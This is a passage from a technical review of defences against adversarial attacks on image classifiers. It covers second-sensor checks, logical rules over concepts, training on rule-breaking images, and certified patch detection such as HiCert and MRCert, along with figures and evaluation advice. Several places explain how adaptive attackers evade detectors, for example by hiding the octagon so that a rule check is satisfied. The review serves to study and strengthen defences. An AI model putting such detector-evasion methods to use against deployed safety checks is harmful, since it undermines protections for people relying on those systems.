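A different kind of sensor provides a more independent check. Changing the pixels of a camera image has no effect on a thermal image or a laser scan of the same scene, so the attacker has to change each input separately. But an attacker who alters the physical object may affect both sensors, and *InfraPatch* (2026) describes patch attacks on vision-language models adapted to infrared images. The second sensor also has to detect the relevant parts. A thermal camera may show a person's arms and legs clearly but not the digits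 on a speed limit sign. UnMask and AmI used only ordinary photographs, so their results don't show how much a second sensor would help.

### Rules about classes and concepts

Rules can also link the outputs of a single network. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, studied classifiers that can give an image several labels. A rule might be that every cat is an animal. Training penalizes outputs that break the rules, even for unlabeled images. After training, the classifier rejects an image if its outputs break the rules by more than a set amount. The method needs no examples of attacks.

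*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, 2023) shows two attacks that each changed the label of the same albatross image to "ostrich". The "black-box" attacker, here meaning one who doesn't know about the defense, left the outputs in conflict with the rules, so the classifier rejected the image. The "white-box" attacker, who knows about the defense and adapts the attack, reduced the conflict until the image passed. Evading the rules generally took a larger perturbation, as the toy model predicts.

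Sotgiu and colleagues found that the rules helped most when the attacker didn't know them. But such rules are hard to keep secret, because many are common knowledge.

Rules also have a logical weakness, because a false description can be perfectly consistent with them. One example is the rule "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". A common way to apply such a rule to a network's confidence scores is to use the lower score for "and", the higher score for "or", and 1 − a for "not a". Under this method, the rule becomes "not both red and octagonal, or a stop sign". The scores in this example are invented.

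| Situation | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stop sign | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack lowers only the label's score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Attack also hides the octagon | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the truth value is the higher of 1 − 0.8 and 0.1, which is 0.2, so a check would raise an alarm. In the third row, hiding the octagon restores the value to 0.9, so the check would accept the input. The reverse rule, that a sign without eight sides is not a stop sign, would accept it too. If the false label is "speed limit", a rule that speed limit signs are round would be more useful, because the attacker would have to make the network detect a round shape as well as hide the octagon.

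### Training on broken rules

A designer can train the network on images that break a rule instead of rejecting them. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) proposed this approach in *Attack logics, not outputs* but only hypothesized its practical benefits. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested it in a later paper with the same main title.

Their method attaches simple concept classifiers to the inner layers of a trained network. It then searches for slightly altered images on which the network breaks a rule, and retrains the network on a mix of these and normal images. For comparison, the researchers also retrained networks on ordinary PGD images, and on images altered so that the network followed the rules more closely. The table gives F1 scores on German traffic signs altered by PGD.

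| Network | No retraining | PGD images | Images that break rules | Images that fit rules better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| ViT | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.909 |

Training on rule-breaking images helped a lot, but PGD training helped every network more. That comparison favors PGD, because the PGD-trained networks had trained on the kind of attack used in the test. Training on images that fit the rules better (last column) helped LeNet-5 as much as training on rule-breaking images, and helped M3 more, even though such images should not teach a network to avoid breaking the rules. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on altered images of any kind.

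The attack images also appear to have been made for the original networks and reused on the retrained ones. If so, an attacker who targeted the retrained networks directly could do much better, as was the case for the networks that Dong and colleagues retrained.

The rules were more useful against shortcuts. Dankworth and colleagues pasted a small colored rectangle into the training images, with a different color for each class, so that a network could learn the rectangles instead of the signs. A ViT trained this way had an F1 score of only 0.132 on the original images. Retraining with PGD images raised the score to 0.926, and retraining with images that broke the rules raised it to 0.939. The rule-breaking images also worked better than PGD images for ResNet-8 and VGG-16, but the difference was at most 0.02 for any network.

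They caution against measuring success by the share of satisfied rules. A network that never detects an octagon can't break the rule about red octagons, whatever it uses to recognize stop signs. They did not test whether broken rules could serve as an alarm.

### A guarantee against small patches

An experiment can show that certain attacks failed, but it can't rule out that a better one would succeed. A certificate is a proof that holds for every attack of a defined kind. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that certified patch detection usually works by covering parts of the image. The proof assumes that the attacker can place one square patch, up to a stated size, anywhere in the image and change its pixels in any way, but can't change anything outside it.

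The defender first chooses a set of masks so that every patch fits inside at least one of them. In an image 10 pixels wide, any patch 2 pixels wide fits inside one of three masks covering pixels 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10. Using the same spacing from top to bottom gives nine square masks for the whole image.

The classifier labels the complete image and nine copies, each with a different mask. The detector raises an alarm if any copy's label differs from the complete image's.

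Suppose a normal photograph shows a stop sign, and the classifier labels all nine masked copies "stop sign". The attacker adds a patch that changes the label of the complete image to "speed limit". One of the masks covers the whole patch, so the copy with that mask is pixel-for-pixel identical to the corresponding copy of the normal photograph. The classifier still labels that copy "stop sign", which differs from "speed limit", so the detector raises an alarm. The proof holds for any patch content, whatever the attacker knows.

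The guarantee depends on the size of the patch. A patch covering pixels 3–5 does not fit inside any of the three masks. Larger masks cover larger patches, but they hide more of the object, so fewer photographs keep the same label in every copy. The proof also does not cover two patches far apart or a faint perturbation of the whole image.

Masking doesn't require a list of parts, but it works only if the part of the object left visible is enough to identify it. In one example from the study, a classifier correctly recognized a 50 km/h sign but labeled some masked copies "100 km/h". The simple method can't certify such an image. CompNets had a similar problem when a patch covered the digits on a sign.

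HiCert, developed by Zhou and colleagues, can certify some of these images. It allows masked copies to have a wrong label if the classifier's confidence in that label is below a threshold. To compensate, its detector also raises an alarm whenever a copy has the same label as the complete image but a confidence below the threshold. If the mask on a wrongly labeled copy covers the patch, the patch can't change that copy's label or low confidence. The detector then raises an alarm either because the copy's label differs from the patched image's or because the labels match and the copy's confidence is low.

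The table shows results for ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image. The classifier was 82.5% accurate on normal photographs. The first two columns are shares of all photographs.

| Method | Correct and certified | Correct, certified and no alarm without a patch | False alarms on correctly labeled photographs | Mislabeled photographs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels must agree | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% |
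| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% | 1.3% |

With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certified nearly every photograph that the classifier labeled correctly, but it raised an alarm on almost half of those photographs when no patch was present. The share that was both certified and free of alarms fell from 69.3% to 42.4%. Zhou and colleagues consider this acceptable for systems in which safety matters more than convenience. The accuracy of labels that passed without an alarm did rise, from 91.3% to 97.5%. The simple method may still be better for a system that needs to act on most of its images.

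A certificate of this kind applies to a normal photograph. The defender doesn't know whether someone has already patched an incoming image, and the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that its label is right. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by certifying the incoming image itself. It compares the labels the image gets when up to four masks are applied at once, and tries to restore the correct label instead of only raising an alarm. The proof assumes that the image is either normal or has a single patch within the size limit.

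On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, MRCert reached an "adversarial certified accuracy" of 35.1%. This measures how well it can certify correct labels for images that are already patched. PatchCURE, the leading earlier method, failed this test completely. MRCert is an advance, but it still leaves most images without a guarantee, even against patches this small.

### What an evaluation should report

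An evaluation should state what the attacker knows about the classifier and, separately, about the check. It should also state how much of the image the attacker may change and whether any wrong label counts as a success. For a certificate, it should give the size, shape and number of patches, as well as the false positive rate.

If there is no proof that a check withstands attack, the researchers need to try seriously to defeat it themselves. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector that switches units off at random, it still caught 60% of the attacks. They then worked out why their attack had failed and redesigned it, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time. A report on a failed attack should therefore explain why it failed. If the check provides no useful gradients, the evaluation should include attacks that work around this.

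Because accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. They also recommend testing on more than MNIST and releasing the code. The developers of seven of the ten detectors they examined had not released theirs.

Detectors should be compared at similar false positive rates. In the robot study, adding a measure of unusual movements to the probe seemed to raise the success rate on tasks by 24.6 percentage points, but the probe alone had flagged 40% to 67% of normal runs. When Trinh and colleagues set both versions to flag about 8% of normal runs, the combination did worse, completing 42.2% of tasks under attack compared with 48.8% for the probe alone. That comparison was still uneven, because the actual false positive rates were 8.5% and 3.7%.

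The choice of measure can also decide the result in advance. The study counted every flagged run as a failure, so neither monitor could have raised the success rate above the 49.8% that the robot achieved without one. For a detector, the undetected rate from the capsule studies is more useful, especially when reported for several limits on the size of the change. Comparing these figures with those for the unprotected classifier shows how much harder the check makes the attack.

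A structural check also needs evidence that the structure matters. Researchers can replace the chosen part units with random ones, shuffle the positions of the parts or reverse the rules, and repeat the informed attack. If the check resists the attack just as well, its strength comes from something other than the parts.
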